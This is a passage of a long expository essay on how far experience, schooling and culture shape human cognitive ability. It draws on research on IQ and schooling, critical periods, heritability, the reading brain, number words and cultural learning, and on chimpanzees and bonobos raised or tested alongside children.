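
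### A year of school and a course of brain training

Schooling is easier to study than chess because laws and birthdays often determine who gets more of it. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 142 estimates of its effect on intelligence tests. According to *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease*, their meta-analysis covered 42 data sets with over 600,000 people and found a gain of roughly 1 to 5 IQ points for each extra year of schooling. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so a gain of 5 is a third of a standard deviation.

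The estimate depends on the method and the stage of education. The highest, 5.23 points, comes from comparing children born just before or just after the cutoff for starting school, who are nearly the same age but differ by a year of schooling. An extra year of basic education later on adds 2.06 points, and a year of higher education adds 1.20.

*A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (2024) questions whether higher education has any effect on ability. Researchers compare students with other people who had the same earlier test scores. But these scores measure ability imperfectly, so those who continued their studies may already have been slightly more able than their scores suggested.

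Norway provided a cleaner test of the effect of basic schooling. Between 1955 and 1972, the country raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different areas. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes an analysis of over 100,000 men who took an IQ test for military service at 19. Each additional year of school raised their scores by an average of 3.7 points.

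The gains differ by stage and may fade, so we can't multiply 5 points a year by twelve years and credit school with 60. Some tests also include things that schools teach, such as vocabulary, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean somebody has become better at learning in general.

Companies that sell brain training promise that kind of general improvement. This requires transfer, meaning an improvement on one task caused by training on another. Faloon's practice with digits did not improve his memory for consonants, and later experiments have mostly found little or no transfer. In *Is the Link from Working Memory to Analogy Causal?* (2014), 18 people who had trained their working memory raised their average digit span from 8.1 to 8.6. The control group's average rose from 7.7 to 8.1, so at most a small part of the gain came from the training. The training also didn't improve people's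 ability to solve analogies.

*Training recollection in healthy older adults* reports clear progress on the trained task but few convincing gains on others. *Can short-term memory be trained?* mentions studies in which Cogmed, a commercial programme, did not significantly improve digit span, even though it includes some practice with lists of letters. Small experiments can't rule out slight benefits, but these studies should have found more improvement if exercising memory strengthened it for every task. School may do better because it teaches skills such as reading and arithmetic, which many other tasks require.

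### Children who left institutions

Severe neglect affects ability much more than an extra year of school does. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* reports that children adopted from institutions at older ages generally had lower IQs. But adoptive parents might have chosen the healthiest children first, so this pattern doesn't establish how much of the difference the institutions caused.

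The Bucharest Early Intervention Project avoided this problem by drawing names from a hat to decide which children would go to foster families. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes the design. Starting in 2001, researchers recruited 136 children, on average 22 months old, from six institutions in Bucharest. They assigned some to foster families they had found and trained, and the rest to the usual institutional care. They also recruited 72 children who had always lived with their own families.

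*Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?* reports that at 54 months, the fostered children had improved on cognitive tests but still scored significantly below children who had never lived in an institution. The improvement is strong evidence that upbringing affects ability. The remaining gap may reflect lasting damage from early neglect. But because nobody had assigned children to institutions at random, it may also reflect differences in their genes or in their mothers' health during pregnancy.

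The researchers did not prevent children in the usual-care group from leaving institutions, and many did leave. By about age 12, the children in the trial had spent from 4 to 100 per cent of their lives in an institution, according to *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression*. Comparing the two groups by their original random assignment therefore probably understates the harm of staying in an institution.

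The trial provides little evidence about how much an especially rich upbringing could raise the ability of a child who already has a caring family. Children can gain a great deal when deprivation ends, but enriching an already adequate upbringing may not help nearly as much.

### When experience comes too late

A critical period is a stretch of development in which certain experience has effects that it cannot fully have later. Vision provides the clearest evidence. A baby born with dense cataracts in both eyes sees almost nothing until surgeons remove them, and each week of delay during the first three or four months makes her later vision less sharp. *An electrophysiological biomarker for the classification of cataract-reversal patients* reports that children born with such cataracts, especially those treated after five months, see considerably worse than children whose cataracts developed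 later, some of whom come close to normal vision, so the same blindness evidently does more harm at the beginning of life.

Sight can still improve after this period. *Restoring Vision through "Project Prakash"* describes a project that treats curably blind children in India and studies how their visual skills develop. By 2013 the project had operated on more than 400 children of widely varying ages. Different parts of vision may have different critical periods, so a child who missed the one for sharpness may still be able to learn to recognise things.

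Researchers disagree about whether there is a critical period for learning a second language. People who start as children usually end up with better grammar than people who start as adults, but a steady decline with age would explain that too. If each year of delay lowered scores on a grammar test by one point, children would outscore adults even though no age was special. If there were a critical period, the effect of each year's delay should change at some particular age. Vanhove (2013), in *The Critical Period Hypothesis in Second Language Acquisition*, reanalysed two data sets that other researchers had presented as evidence for a critical period. He did not find the predicted pattern consistently across the two, and concluded that no critical period governs second-language learning.

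Those who believe in a critical period for language learning disagree about when it ends. *The Bilingual Native Speaker Competence* cites one estimate of three and a half years and another, from Joshua Hartshorne and colleagues, of the late teens, based on data from more than 600,000 people. The main difficulty, even with a sample that large, is that people who start later have usually had less practice by any given age. A 30-year-old who began learning English at 10 has had 20 years of practice, while one who began at 20 has had 10. To separate the effects of starting age and practice, researchers have to make assumptions about how learning proceeds.

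Results also depend on which native speakers the learners have to match. *Is Adult Second Language Acquisition Defective?* (2020) compares two groups of native speakers who took the same grammar test. The normal range was 83 to 100 in the group that better represented the British population, and 89 to 100 in a more educated group. A learner who scored 85 would fall within the first range but not the second. Even an agreed cutoff would not show by what age a child must start learning a first language, because every second-language learner already has one.

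### What heritability leaves open

Heritability is the share of a population's variance in a trait that is associated with genetic differences. In the simplest case, where genes and environments vary independently and their effects add up, it is the variance due to genes divided by the total variance. A country whose children average 100 on a test might first make all its schools equally good without changing their average quality, and then improve every school by the same amount.

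| | Variance from genes | Variance from environments | Heritability | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal schools | 135 | 90 | 135/225 = 60% | 100 |
| Equal schools | 135 | 15 | 135/150 = 90% | 100 |
| Equal and better schools | 135 | 15 | 135/150 = 90% | 110 |

Equalising the schools raises heritability from 60 to 90 per cent, because children now differ in little besides their genes. The genes themselves have not changed. Improving the schools then adds 10 points to every child's score and leaves heritability unchanged. So high heritability does not prove that ability has a fixed ceiling.

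It also does not show that upbringing can change ability without limit. Once the schools are equal, the standard deviation of environmental effects is only √15, or about 3.9 points. Moving a child from an average environment to one two standard deviations better would add about 8 points. Adding 30 would require an environment far better than nearly all those that children now have, and such an environment may not exist.

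*Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022), a study of 6,567 real children aged 9 to 11, fits this picture. Schooling improved their working memory and intelligence scores. So did a higher polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. But there was no sign that schooling helped children with high polygenic scores more than those with low ones, so it apparently raised both groups' scores and left the gap between them about the same.

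A low heritability doesn't mean that a trait is easy to change. Heritability describes differences between people, so it can't reveal a limit that they all share. Most people who have fewer than ten fingers lost the others in accidents, so genes explain little of the variation in finger number. But we have ten fingers because of our genes, and training can't add another. Similarly, if everyone could hold exactly four unfamiliar items in mind at once, the heritability of that limit would be undefined because it wouldn't vary, even if genes alone had set it.

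The human range, from the weakest performers to the best, is a better guide to what the species can do, but only because it shows what somebody has already done. Before Faloon, the longest digit span in the scientific literature was about 20. Hambrick and colleagues put the world record at 547 in 2020. The human brain can hardly have evolved in those forty years, so people had presumably been capable of such feats all along, though no test of untrained people would have revealed it. Faloon's method also relied on things he had not invented, including decimal numbers, stopwatches and the mile.

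## What culture adds to the mind

People owe their ability to read to earlier people, and it is a better example of such a debt than Faloon's memory for digits. Writing is about 5,000 years old, and for most of that time hardly anyone could read, so natural selection can't have produced a part of the brain for reading. Yet nearly every literate adult has an area that responds more strongly to words than to other images. It lies on the underside of the left hemisphere, towards the back, and researchers call it the visual word form area. *The reading brain* (Ghuman, Fiez and Boring, 2026) notes that people with damage to this area may have to read one letter at a time, though they can still write.

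### How reading gets into the brain

In *Cultural Recycling of Cortical Maps*, Dehaene and Cohen (2007) propose the neuronal recycling hypothesis, that a new cultural skill takes over brain circuits that evolved for something else. It can do so only if some circuits already do nearly the right job and are plastic enough to change. For reading, these would be circuits in the part of visual cortex that recognises objects and faces.

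Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues scanned the brains of 63 Portuguese and Brazilian adults for *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* (2010). Ten could not read, 31 had learned as children, and 22 had never gone to school but had learned as adults. The late learners helped separate the effects of reading from those of school, which a comparison of schooled readers with unschooled non-readers can't do.

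Differences in reading skill accounted for nearly half of the variance in the word area's response to strings of letters. Most of the increase came with a modest level of literacy, and late learners showed nearly all the changes that schooled readers did. One region that handles speech sounds also responded about twice as strongly to spoken sentences in readers as in people who could not read. However, the late learners read slowly and used a wider set of areas on both sides of the brain. Dehaene and colleagues leave open whether more practice would have removed these differences.

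If reading recycles older circuits, learning to read should also weaken their earlier functions. In people who could not read, the word area responded to faces, tools and checkerboards. Its response to faces was weaker in schooled readers from a similar social background. But the areas that responded most strongly to faces were unaffected, and the loss appeared mainly in people who had learned to read as children. Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction*, scanned another group of adults, from illiterate to highly literate, and found no loss.

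Neither comparison could control for everything else that distinguishes readers from non-readers, so Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues (2024), in *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex*, randomly assigned five-year-olds to 30 hours of lessons in either letters or spoken language. Among the children who learned letters, responses to words and faces tended to rise together, with a correlation of about 0.48. If words had displaced faces, the children whose response to words grew most should have lost the most response to faces. But after only two weeks, their word area did not yet prefer words, and competition may take years to appear. Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times around their first year of school. *A unified model for cross-modal plasticity and skill acquisition*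 reports that in this study and a similar one, responses to words emerged in places that had earlier preferred tools or limbs.

So the evidence that reading impairs other brain functions is weak. The hypothesis does better at explaining the word area's location. In *Origins of the specialization for letters and numbers in ventral occipitotemporal cortex*, Hannagan, Amedi and colleagues describe people blind from birth whose word area responds when they read Braille. After they spend a few hours with a device that turns images into sounds, the area also responds to written words converted this way, so its location can't depend only on what letters look like. Ghuman and colleagues attribute the location to connections that predate reading, which link the area to networks for naming objects and for matching lip movements with speech. Readers need both kinds of connection because they can sound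 out an invented word such as "lerm" but have to recognize "yacht" as a whole.

Other primates have much of the visual equipment. Baboons learned over tens of thousands of trials to tell written English words from non-words, and they did better than chance on strings they had never seen. According to MIT, researchers then recorded about 500 sites in the visual cortex of macaques while the animals looked at some 2,000 strings of letters. The macaques had no training, but *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing* found that a simple statistical rule could use their neural activity to separate words from non-words about as well as the baboons had. (None of these animals can read, since they have no language for the letters to stand for.)

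Dehaene told Cook, in *Your Brain on Books*, that the brain is "a much more constrained organ than we think", and that culture evolved to be learnable by the brain. His evidence includes the finding by Marc Changizi, an American researcher, that the world's scripts share a set of basic shapes, such as T, L and Y. The same shapes are common in natural scenes, and some neurons in monkeys respond to them. Beginning readers' confusion of b and d also supports his view. The visual system treats mirror images as equivalent, so that a cup looks like the same cup whether its handle is on the left or the right, and children have to unlearn this habit to tell the two letters apart. A commentary from WEKU (2011), an American radio station, argued nearly the opposite: a social practice created the brain's systems for reading, so explaining why our brains are as they are requires studying culture.

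These conclusions are compatible. The cortex took on a task for which evolution had not prepared it, and its older wiring influenced which part handled the task and what made it difficult. We can't judge from existing scripts how strictly such wiring limits what people can learn, because a script nobody could learn would not have survived. Dehaene's example of complex numbers suggests that the limits may be fairly loose. People thought these numbers impossible to understand, but came to understand them after a mathematician described them as points on a plane. Our sense of space may have determined the form in which we could grasp the idea.

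### Counting with and without words

Dehaene thinks arithmetic recycles an older system too. Infants and many animals have an approximate sense of number that depends on ratios, so they can distinguish 10 objects from 20 much more easily than 13 from 14. Representing exact quantities above three or four seems to require something else, and number words are the obvious candidate.

Peter Gordon tested this idea among the Pirahã of the Brazilian Amazon and reported in 2004 that they could not exactly match sets of more than about three objects. *Number as a cognitive technology* (Frank, Everett and colleagues, 2008) reports that the Pirahã language has no word for any exact quantity, even one. But the Pirahã in that study matched large sets perfectly when they could see the objects, and made mistakes when they had to remember them. The researchers concluded that number words are a technology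 for keeping track of quantities and do not create the concept of an exact quantity. *Language as a Cognitive Technology* (Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson, 2008) reports that English speakers perform much like the Pirahã when they are prevented from counting.

Cognition and Culture's *The debate over maths in the Amazon* reports that Dehaene doubted the Pirahã result and that Spelke suspected experimental bias. In 2012 Caleb Everett and Keren Madora found that Pirahã speakers could not reliably match larger sets even with the objects in view. They suggested that villagers in the earlier study had done better because they had already been taught invented number words. Even success at matching would not quite settle the question, because someone can get the number right by putting down one block for each block she sees, without having any idea of "exactly eight".

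da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language*, review evidence from other groups. The Mundurukú, also of Brazil, have expressions for numbers up to five but use them loosely. They are good at approximate comparisons, and their performance on exact tasks declines as the sets get larger. Among the Tsimane' of Bolivia, some people can count to only about 20 and others past 40, though they share a language. On the harder matching tasks, people who could count only to about 20 tended to switch to estimating when the quantity exceeded the highest number they knew. That is better evidence for the importance of counting than a comparison between two peoples, who differ in many other ways. But people who count higher may also have had more practice with quantities.

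da Silva Sinha and colleagues themselves tested 12 speakers of Awetý, a Brazilian language that earlier work had credited with five or ten number terms. It turned out to have twenty. Up to that number, its speakers did about as well as 12 speakers of Portuguese. The study corrects a mistake about one language, but it can't show what happens beyond the last number word, because the tasks stopped there. Words may not be the only solution either. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* cites research on Australian children whose languages lack words for large exact numbers. They did as well as English-speaking children in Melbourne on several exact tasks, and they did it by using spatial arrangements.

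The mental abacus is another way to handle exact numbers without words. Children in several Asian countries learn to calculate on an abacus and then on an imagined one. In a common design, each column represents a digit and has one bead worth five and four worth one. In 2012 Michael Frank and David Barner reported that Indian children skilled in this method could calculate with little trouble while repeating speech. The children apparently stored each column as a separate visual object and could hold only three or four columns, about as many objects as anyone can keep in visual memory. In a three-year trial with 204 Indian schoolchildren, published in 2016, Barner and colleagues found that lessons in the method improved arithmetic more than the same amount of extra conventional teaching. The lessons did not increase the children's working memory but, like Faloon's technique, helped them use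 it better.

### Are imitation and language gadgets?

Children learn reading and counting from other people, with the help of abilities such as imitation and language. Many psychologists think those abilities are at least partly innate. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that they are cultural products too. In her view, culture provides both what people think and the mechanisms they think with. She argues that genes make a modest contribution, which is to make babies sociable and attentive to faces and voices, and to give them unusually powerful general processes for learning, memory and self-control.

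Imitation shows how this might work. A baby who sees her father raise his eyebrows can't see her own, so she needs some other way to know which muscles to move. Heyes thinks she learns it by association. Adults constantly copy babies' expressions, and babies also see themselves in mirrors, so they often see a movement while feeling themselves make it. In 2007 Caroline Catmur, Vincent Walsh and Heyes trained adults to move the little finger when they saw an index finger move, and the reverse. Afterwards, the sight of a moving index finger primed the muscles of the little finger. The experiment shows that ordinary experience would be enough to strengthen or reverse such a link, though an innate link could also be open to retraining.

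Heyes compares mind-reading, the ability to work out what others think and want, to reading print, in that children learn mind-reading from adults who talk about thoughts and feelings. Some of the best evidence comes from Nicaragua, where deaf children who came together in new schools from the late 1970s created a sign language. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas found that adults from the first generation of signers had few signs for mental states and were poor at predicting what a person with a false belief would do. About two years later, they had learned more of these signs and made better predictions.

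The same sign language is also the best evidence against Heyes's view of language. Nobody gave these children a language to learn, so they made one, and younger children who joined them made its grammar more systematic than the signing they saw. By contrast, children who grow up among illiterate adults do not invent writing, and societies went without it for tens of thousands of years. No known society lacks language, imitation or mind-reading, though some group would probably have lost one of these abilities if culture alone built them.

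Heyes can answer that the Nicaraguan children had seen their relatives' gestures, that successive groups of children needed years to develop the grammar, and that no group would willingly give up anything so useful. But she also has to explain why natural selection didn't make such vital skills easier to learn. She argues that cultural mechanisms change too fast for genetic evolution to keep up. This is plausible for a particular society's conventions but less so for imitation, which has presumably been useful in much the same way for a very long time. Her account is convincing about how children might learn to imitate but much less so about language, where she is also more tentative.

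### Solutions that nobody worked out

Our ability to learn from others, whatever its origin, lets groups accumulate knowledge. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson began to model this process mathematically in the 1980s, and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich popularized their work in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). All three argue that human success depends less on individual cleverness than on groups preserving solutions that no individual could have invented.

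Henrich's best example is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling the root removes the bitterness and prevents immediate illness, so a sensible cook might conclude that the other steps are unnecessary. If she skipped them, her family could develop chronic poisoning years later, with nothing to connect it to the missing steps.

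Some invented numbers show why one person could hardly work this out. If a recipe has ten steps that a cook might do or omit, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible recipes. If it takes five years to find out whether a recipe is safe, testing them all one by one would take her 5,120 years. But a thousand families with slightly different habits test up to a thousand recipes at once. Their neighbours need only copy the healthy families, and nobody has to know why a step matters. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich think people do copy in this way, preferring what successful or respected people do, or what many people do.

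Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this last point in 2019. Volunteers in chains of five adjusted weights on the spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a track as fast as possible. Each had five attempts and could see the previous person's last two arrangements. The wheels got faster along the chains, but the volunteers' understanding of what made them fast did not improve.

The psychologist Steven Pinker gives individuals more credit, arguing that humans evolved to reason about cause and effect and that hunter-gatherers often know very well why their traps and poisons work. A wheel with four weights, unlike a jet engine, is also simple enough to improve by small changes. Causal reasoning and the accumulation of small changes surely both play a part. If Pinker is right, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems belongs largely to individual minds, whereas on the other account much of it belongs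 to a population with enough people and time to make useful mistakes.

### A person, a notebook or a civilisation

A population that relies on memory can preserve only what somebody living still knows. Writing removes that limit, and *Psychologie cognitive expérimentale*, a summary of Dehaene's lectures, calls it a true extension of our memory. Writing also extends what one person can work out. Few people can multiply 347 by 86 in their heads. On paper they work out 347 × 6 = 2,082 and 347 × 80 = 27,760, then add the results to get 29,842. They deal with only a digit or two at a time, and the page holds the rest. The method also depends on good notation, since nobody can line up CCCXLVII and LXXXVI in columns and multiply them the same way. A calculator carries out the steps too.

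In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who looks up the address of a museum in his notebook. They argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because he uses it the way other people use their memories. Critics such as Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that regularly using a thing doesn't make it part of the mind.

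Claims about human generality depend on what counts as the learner, whoever is right about Otto. A person is Turing complete only if she has unlimited paper. Hassabis offered the Boeing 747 as evidence of the brain's generality. A civilisation can build one, but no single person knows how to make every part of it.

A civilisation can do more than any one brain in it can. Still, somebody had to learn every part of the work behind an aircraft, and the same kind of brain can learn to be a metallurgist, a pilot or an accountant, so aircraft are good evidence that individuals can acquire a wide range of skills with the help of culture. They are much weaker evidence that one person could understand everything, because a group can succeed at something that none of its members understands, as the story of manioc shows. A language model trained on trillions of words has received a large part of a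 civilisation's culture, so the fair comparison is with an educated person who has a library.

### What universals can prove

In *Human Universals* (1991), the anthropologist Donald Brown listed hundreds of things that he believed every known society has, including music, jokes, gossip and mourning. So much overlap would be surprising if culture could make anything of a human mind. Dehaene goes further and holds that structures found across cultures ultimately trace back to particular brain systems.

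But shared circumstances can produce shared outcomes without a dedicated mechanism. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that people everywhere throw spears sharp end first, which doesn't require a genetic explanation. People everywhere also die, have parents and quarrel over food, so it isn't surprising that every society has customs for dealing with these things. Borrowing and common ancestry can also produce similarities. The Awetý number system stops at twenty, perhaps because people have twenty fingers and toes. But some Awetý speakers also know Kamaiurá, a neighbouring language whose number words reach twenty as well, so one group may have copied the other. The Latin, Greek and Hebrew alphabets have a common ancestor, so their shared shapes aren't independent discoveries. Chinese characters are better evidence for Dehaene, although anyone who writes by hand has a reason to prefer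 a few simple strokes.

One way to separate these explanations is to look for features that persist when circumstances change. The word area fits this description fairly well, because it appears in much the same place in people who read Chinese, Hebrew or English, and even in blind people who read by touch. So does the approximate sense of number, which people have with or without number words or schooling, and which other animals share. Both are good evidence of built-in structure, but neither sets an upper limit on what people can learn, just as walking is universal and doesn't prevent people from learning to ride bicycles.

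## What other animals can and cannot learn

Watson asked for a dozen human infants to raise however he chose. Other researchers have instead raised animals of other species as if they were human children. Most chose chimpanzees, which, along with bonobos, are our closest living relatives. If people get most of their abilities from the household and culture around them, these apes should have acquired many of the same abilities.

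### Chimpanzees in the family

In 1931 the psychologist Winthrop Kellogg and his wife Luella took in Gua, a chimpanzee aged seven and a half months, and raised her for nine months with their son Donald, who was ten weeks older. They dressed her in rompers and shoes, fed her in a high chair, and praised her as they praised him.

Kellogg (1933), in *The Ape and the Child*, reports that after two months Gua, a chimpanzee raised with his son Donald, responded distinctively to seven words or phrases and Donald to two. In the fifth month she still led by 21 to 20, but by the end of the study Donald had 68 and she had 58. She ate with a spoon, drank from a glass and opened doors better than most children of her age. Once, when Kellogg told her to stay on a stool about a metre away from him, she got down, pushed the stool up to him and climbed back on.

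She never said a word. The Kelloggs spent months saying "papa" to her every day and moving her lips with their fingers, without success. Donald babbled constantly and Gua did not babble at all. (Donald wasn't a great talker either. He never had more than three words in use in any month, and he copied Gua's barks.)

The Kelloggs thought that most of Gua's childlike behaviour depended on the household, but that the household had little to do with the ways she differed from a child, such as her poor imitation and short attention span. They based this judgement on one ape and one boy. Chimpanzees also mature faster than humans, which helped Gua early on, and the experiment ended when Donald was about 19 months old, around the age when many children begin to learn words quickly.

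Keith and Catherine Hayes kept a chimpanzee, Viki, for much longer. They adopted her in 1947, a few days after her birth, and she lived with them for six years. She hardly babbled, so they began voice lessons when she was five months old, as Mississippi State University's *Viki Says "Mama"* describes. She needed five months of rewards to learn to make even a crude sound reliably on command. They then shaped her mouth by hand, and she eventually learned "mama", "papa", "cup" and "up".

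*Language Instruction in the Laboratory* credits Viki with recognising 35 to 40 spoken words but not with any ability to combine them. Accounts differ on how well she used her four words. Mississippi State University says she learned to use "mama", "papa" and "cup" appropriately, while *How Animals Communicate*, in a chapter by researchers who taught chimpanzees to sign, says that her words were often inaudible and that she applied them to the wrong objects. She was good at other things, and at four she stood a length of timber on end, climbed it and leapt to reach a reward hanging from a tree.

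Zimmer (2024) reports in the New York Times that by the 1980s many scientists had dismissed such experiments, partly because taking an infant from its mother is likely to be traumatic. But the recordings are still useful. Some researchers had argued that apes lack the brain circuits needed to control the voice and mouth together. *Chimpanzee utterances refute purported missing links for novel vocalizations and syllabic speech* (Ekström, Gannon and colleagues, 2024) tested this with old footage of two other chimpanzees, Johnny and Renata, who seemed to say "mama".

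Ekström and colleagues mixed one utterance from each of the two chimpanzees with recordings of people who had Parkinson's disease, and told 61 listeners that all the speakers were human. For each of the chimpanzees' four consonants, listeners wrote "m" in between 57 and 86 per cent of the usable transcriptions. Wild chimpanzees aren't known to make such a sound, so the two had probably learned it. The researchers conclude that chimpanzees have the neural building blocks of speech. They may be right, but nobody knows how much training these two animals had, and we still need to explain why Viki learned so few words in six years.

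### Signs without sentences

Chimpanzees gesture readily, so Allen and Beatrix Gardner tried teaching one American Sign Language instead of speech. In 1966 they obtained Washoe, who was about a year old, and housed her in a trailer in their garden in Nevada. Everyone used only signs around her. To teach "tickle", for example, they moved her hands through the sign and then tickled her. They counted a sign as learned when she had made it correctly and without help on fifteen consecutive days. By October 1970 she had learned more than 130 signs, according to *How Animals Communicate*.

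The Gardners also tested her with photographs that the person recording her answers couldn't see, to prevent hints. In one early test she named 53 out of 99 correctly, when guessing would have given about three. Many of her mistakes were close, such as "brush" for a comb or "dog" for a cat. This is good evidence that she connected signs with kinds of object. She also combined signs, and once signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Lucy, a chimpanzee in Oklahoma, bit into a radish and called it "cry hurt food".

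The psychologist Herbert Terrace wanted to know whether such combinations were sentences. His chimpanzee, Nim, lived with people from the age of two weeks and learned 125 signs. *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (Terrace, Petitto and colleagues, 1979) analysed more than 19,000 of Nim's combinations and found some order in them. In two-sign combinations, "more" came first 974 times and second only 124 times. A simple habit of putting certain signs first or last could not explain the overall pattern.

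But the average length of Nim's utterances stayed about the same for 19 months. Children start with an average of between one and two words and steadily lengthen their utterances to say more. When Nim produced a long string, he mostly repeated himself. His longest had sixteen signs, but only five different ones: "give", "orange", "me", "eat" and "you".

Terrace and colleagues then watched three and a half hours of videotape and found that Nim's teachers had usually signed first. About 39 per cent of Nim's replies contained only signs that the teacher had just used, compared with 18 per cent for children at a similar stage. He expanded on his teacher's signs 7 per cent of the time, against 21 per cent for the children. He signed at the same time as his teacher in 71 per cent of the utterances examined, usually because he had interrupted.

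Terrace and colleagues found the same problem in films of Washoe. In one film, her teacher prompted her or made similar signs before each of the 35 combinations. They also pointed out that she had often been asked to name birds and water, so she may simply have named both when she saw the swan.

Defenders of the signing projects blamed Nim's training, which involved many teachers and a lot of drill. In 1989 Chris O'Sullivan and Carey Page Yeager reported that Nim signed more spontaneously and interrupted less when his companion chatted with him instead of drilling him. Roger Fouts, who worked with Washoe, reported that her adopted son Loulis picked up signs from other chimpanzees without human teaching. These reports weaken the charge that apes only imitate their teachers, but they don't explain why Nim's utterances stopped getting longer.

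Terrace has since argued, in *Why Chimpanzees Can't Learn Language*, that chimpanzees can't learn even words, because they use signs to demand rewards and never simply to name things. This seems like a demanding standard for learning a word. Washoe may have wanted a treat for naming a photograph, but she still had to know which sign went with it.

Sarah, a chimpanzee who used coloured pieces of plastic as words, is also a hard case. Her piece for "apple" was blue, but when asked what colour an apple was, she chose the piece for "red". According to *Evidence of Grammatical Knowledge in Apes*, when given "Sarah insert apple pail banana dish", she correctly put the apple in the pail and the banana in the dish. Terrace and colleagues were more sceptical about the sentences she produced. Pigeons can learn to peck four colours in a fixed order, and if we named the colours "Mary", "give", "apple"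 and "Sarah", the pigeons would appear to be writing sentences too.

### What Kanzi understood

The most successful ape in these projects, a bonobo named Kanzi, learned without formal lessons. In the early 1980s Sue Savage-Rumbaugh was trying to teach his adoptive mother, Matata, to communicate by pressing symbols on a board. Matata made little progress, but Kanzi, then an infant, picked up the symbols by watching. His board eventually had 395 symbols, according to *Bo-NO-bouba-kiki*.

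Kanzi also came to understand a lot of spoken English. In a study published in 1993, Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues gave the same 660 spoken requests to Kanzi, then eight, and a two-year-old girl. Kanzi carried out 72 per cent correctly and the girl 66 per cent. The American radio station KUNR (2026) says he outperformed her, while Lyn (2011) calls their comprehension very similar. Either way, the girl was a quarter of his age and only beginning to learn English.

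Kanzi could have guessed many of the requests from the nouns alone, since there is only one sensible thing to do with a telephone and a table. Pairs of requests with opposite meanings, such as putting a ball on a rock or a rock on a ball, were a better test. Kanzi did much better than chance on these, so he used word order.

Kanzi did badly with a different construction. *The evolution of hierarchically structured communication* describes the linguist Robert Truswell's reanalysis of requests such as "Fetch the oil and the tomato". To obey, a listener has to treat "the oil and the tomato" as a single unit. Truswell reasoned that if Kanzi couldn't do this, he would bring only the oil, only the tomato, or both by luck, each a third of the time. On the 18 usable requests he brought both about a fifth of the time, whereas the girl succeeded about two thirds of the time. Kanzi probably wasn't just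 forgetting one of the objects, because he coped with two in requests such as "Put the telephone on the TV". But this evidence comes from only 18 requests to one bonobo, and Sarah's performance with the pail and dish suggests that apes may sometimes manage to group words.

*Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo* (Bastos and Krupenye, 2026) describes experiments done late in Kanzi's life. An experimenter pretended to pour juice into two empty cups, pretended to empty one, and asked him where the juice was. He usually pointed to the correct cup. When he could choose between real and pretend juice, he usually chose the real juice, so he probably didn't believe the pretend juice was there. The researchers repeated the first test with an imaginary grape, and he was right 68.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

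Psychologists had often regarded pretence as uniquely human. In Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend*, the psychologist Paul Harris says that following someone else's pretence, as Kanzi did, is still a long way from what two-year-olds do, since they invent their own. Kanzi died in March 2025, and Mongabay's *A bonobo named Kanzi could play pretend challenging ideas about animal imaginations* (2026) reports that researchers hope to test apes without his unusual upbringing. Until they do, we won't know whether his upbringing gave him the ability or only made it possible to test him.

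Wild bonobos may also combine their calls in more complex ways than anyone had realised. In 2025 Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend published an analysis of 700 recordings from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. For each recording, they noted about 300 features of the situation, such as what the caller was doing and what happened next. They used these to estimate what each call meant, then checked whether the meaning of a pair of calls was related to the meanings of its parts. Four kinds of pair passed this test, and in three of them one call seemed to modify the other, as "bad" does in "bad dancer", which means someone who dances badly, not a bad person who dances.

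The neurobiologist Johan Bolhuis objected that language needs rules for building phrases and larger units, not just pairs of words (Zimmer, 2025). Townsend replied that pairing calls may have been a first step towards such rules. Bolhuis's objection matches the limit that Kanzi and Nim reached. All three lines of evidence are consistent with apes making some simple combinations, but none shows an ape building larger expressions out of smaller ones without an obvious limit, as every normal child learns to do.

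### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

Studies of single famous animals can't show how species compare on average. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a reward hidden under moving cups, comparing quantities or choosing a tool that would work. Others were social, such as following a pointing finger to find a reward or copying someone else's solution to a problem.

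On the physical tests, the children and the chimpanzees both averaged 68 per cent, and the orangutans averaged 59. Chimpanzees used a stick to reach a reward better than the children did. On the social tests, the children averaged 74 per cent, the chimpanzees 36 and the orangutans 33. The gap was widest in social learning. After a demonstrator showed how to get a reward out of a tube, most children copied the method, while most apes tried their own, such as biting the tube.

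Herrmann and her colleagues inferred that humans evolved special skills for learning from others, and that these skills appear before children get much better than apes at understanding the physical world. If they are right, a small child starts out better than an ape at acquiring abilities from other people, but not better at everything.

Critics, including the primatologists Christophe Boesch and Frans de Waal, objected that the conditions weren't equal. The children had a parent nearby and learned from another human, while the apes were in enclosures, had often lost their mothers, and had to learn from a human rather than another ape. These differences matter more for a social test than for a test with cups.

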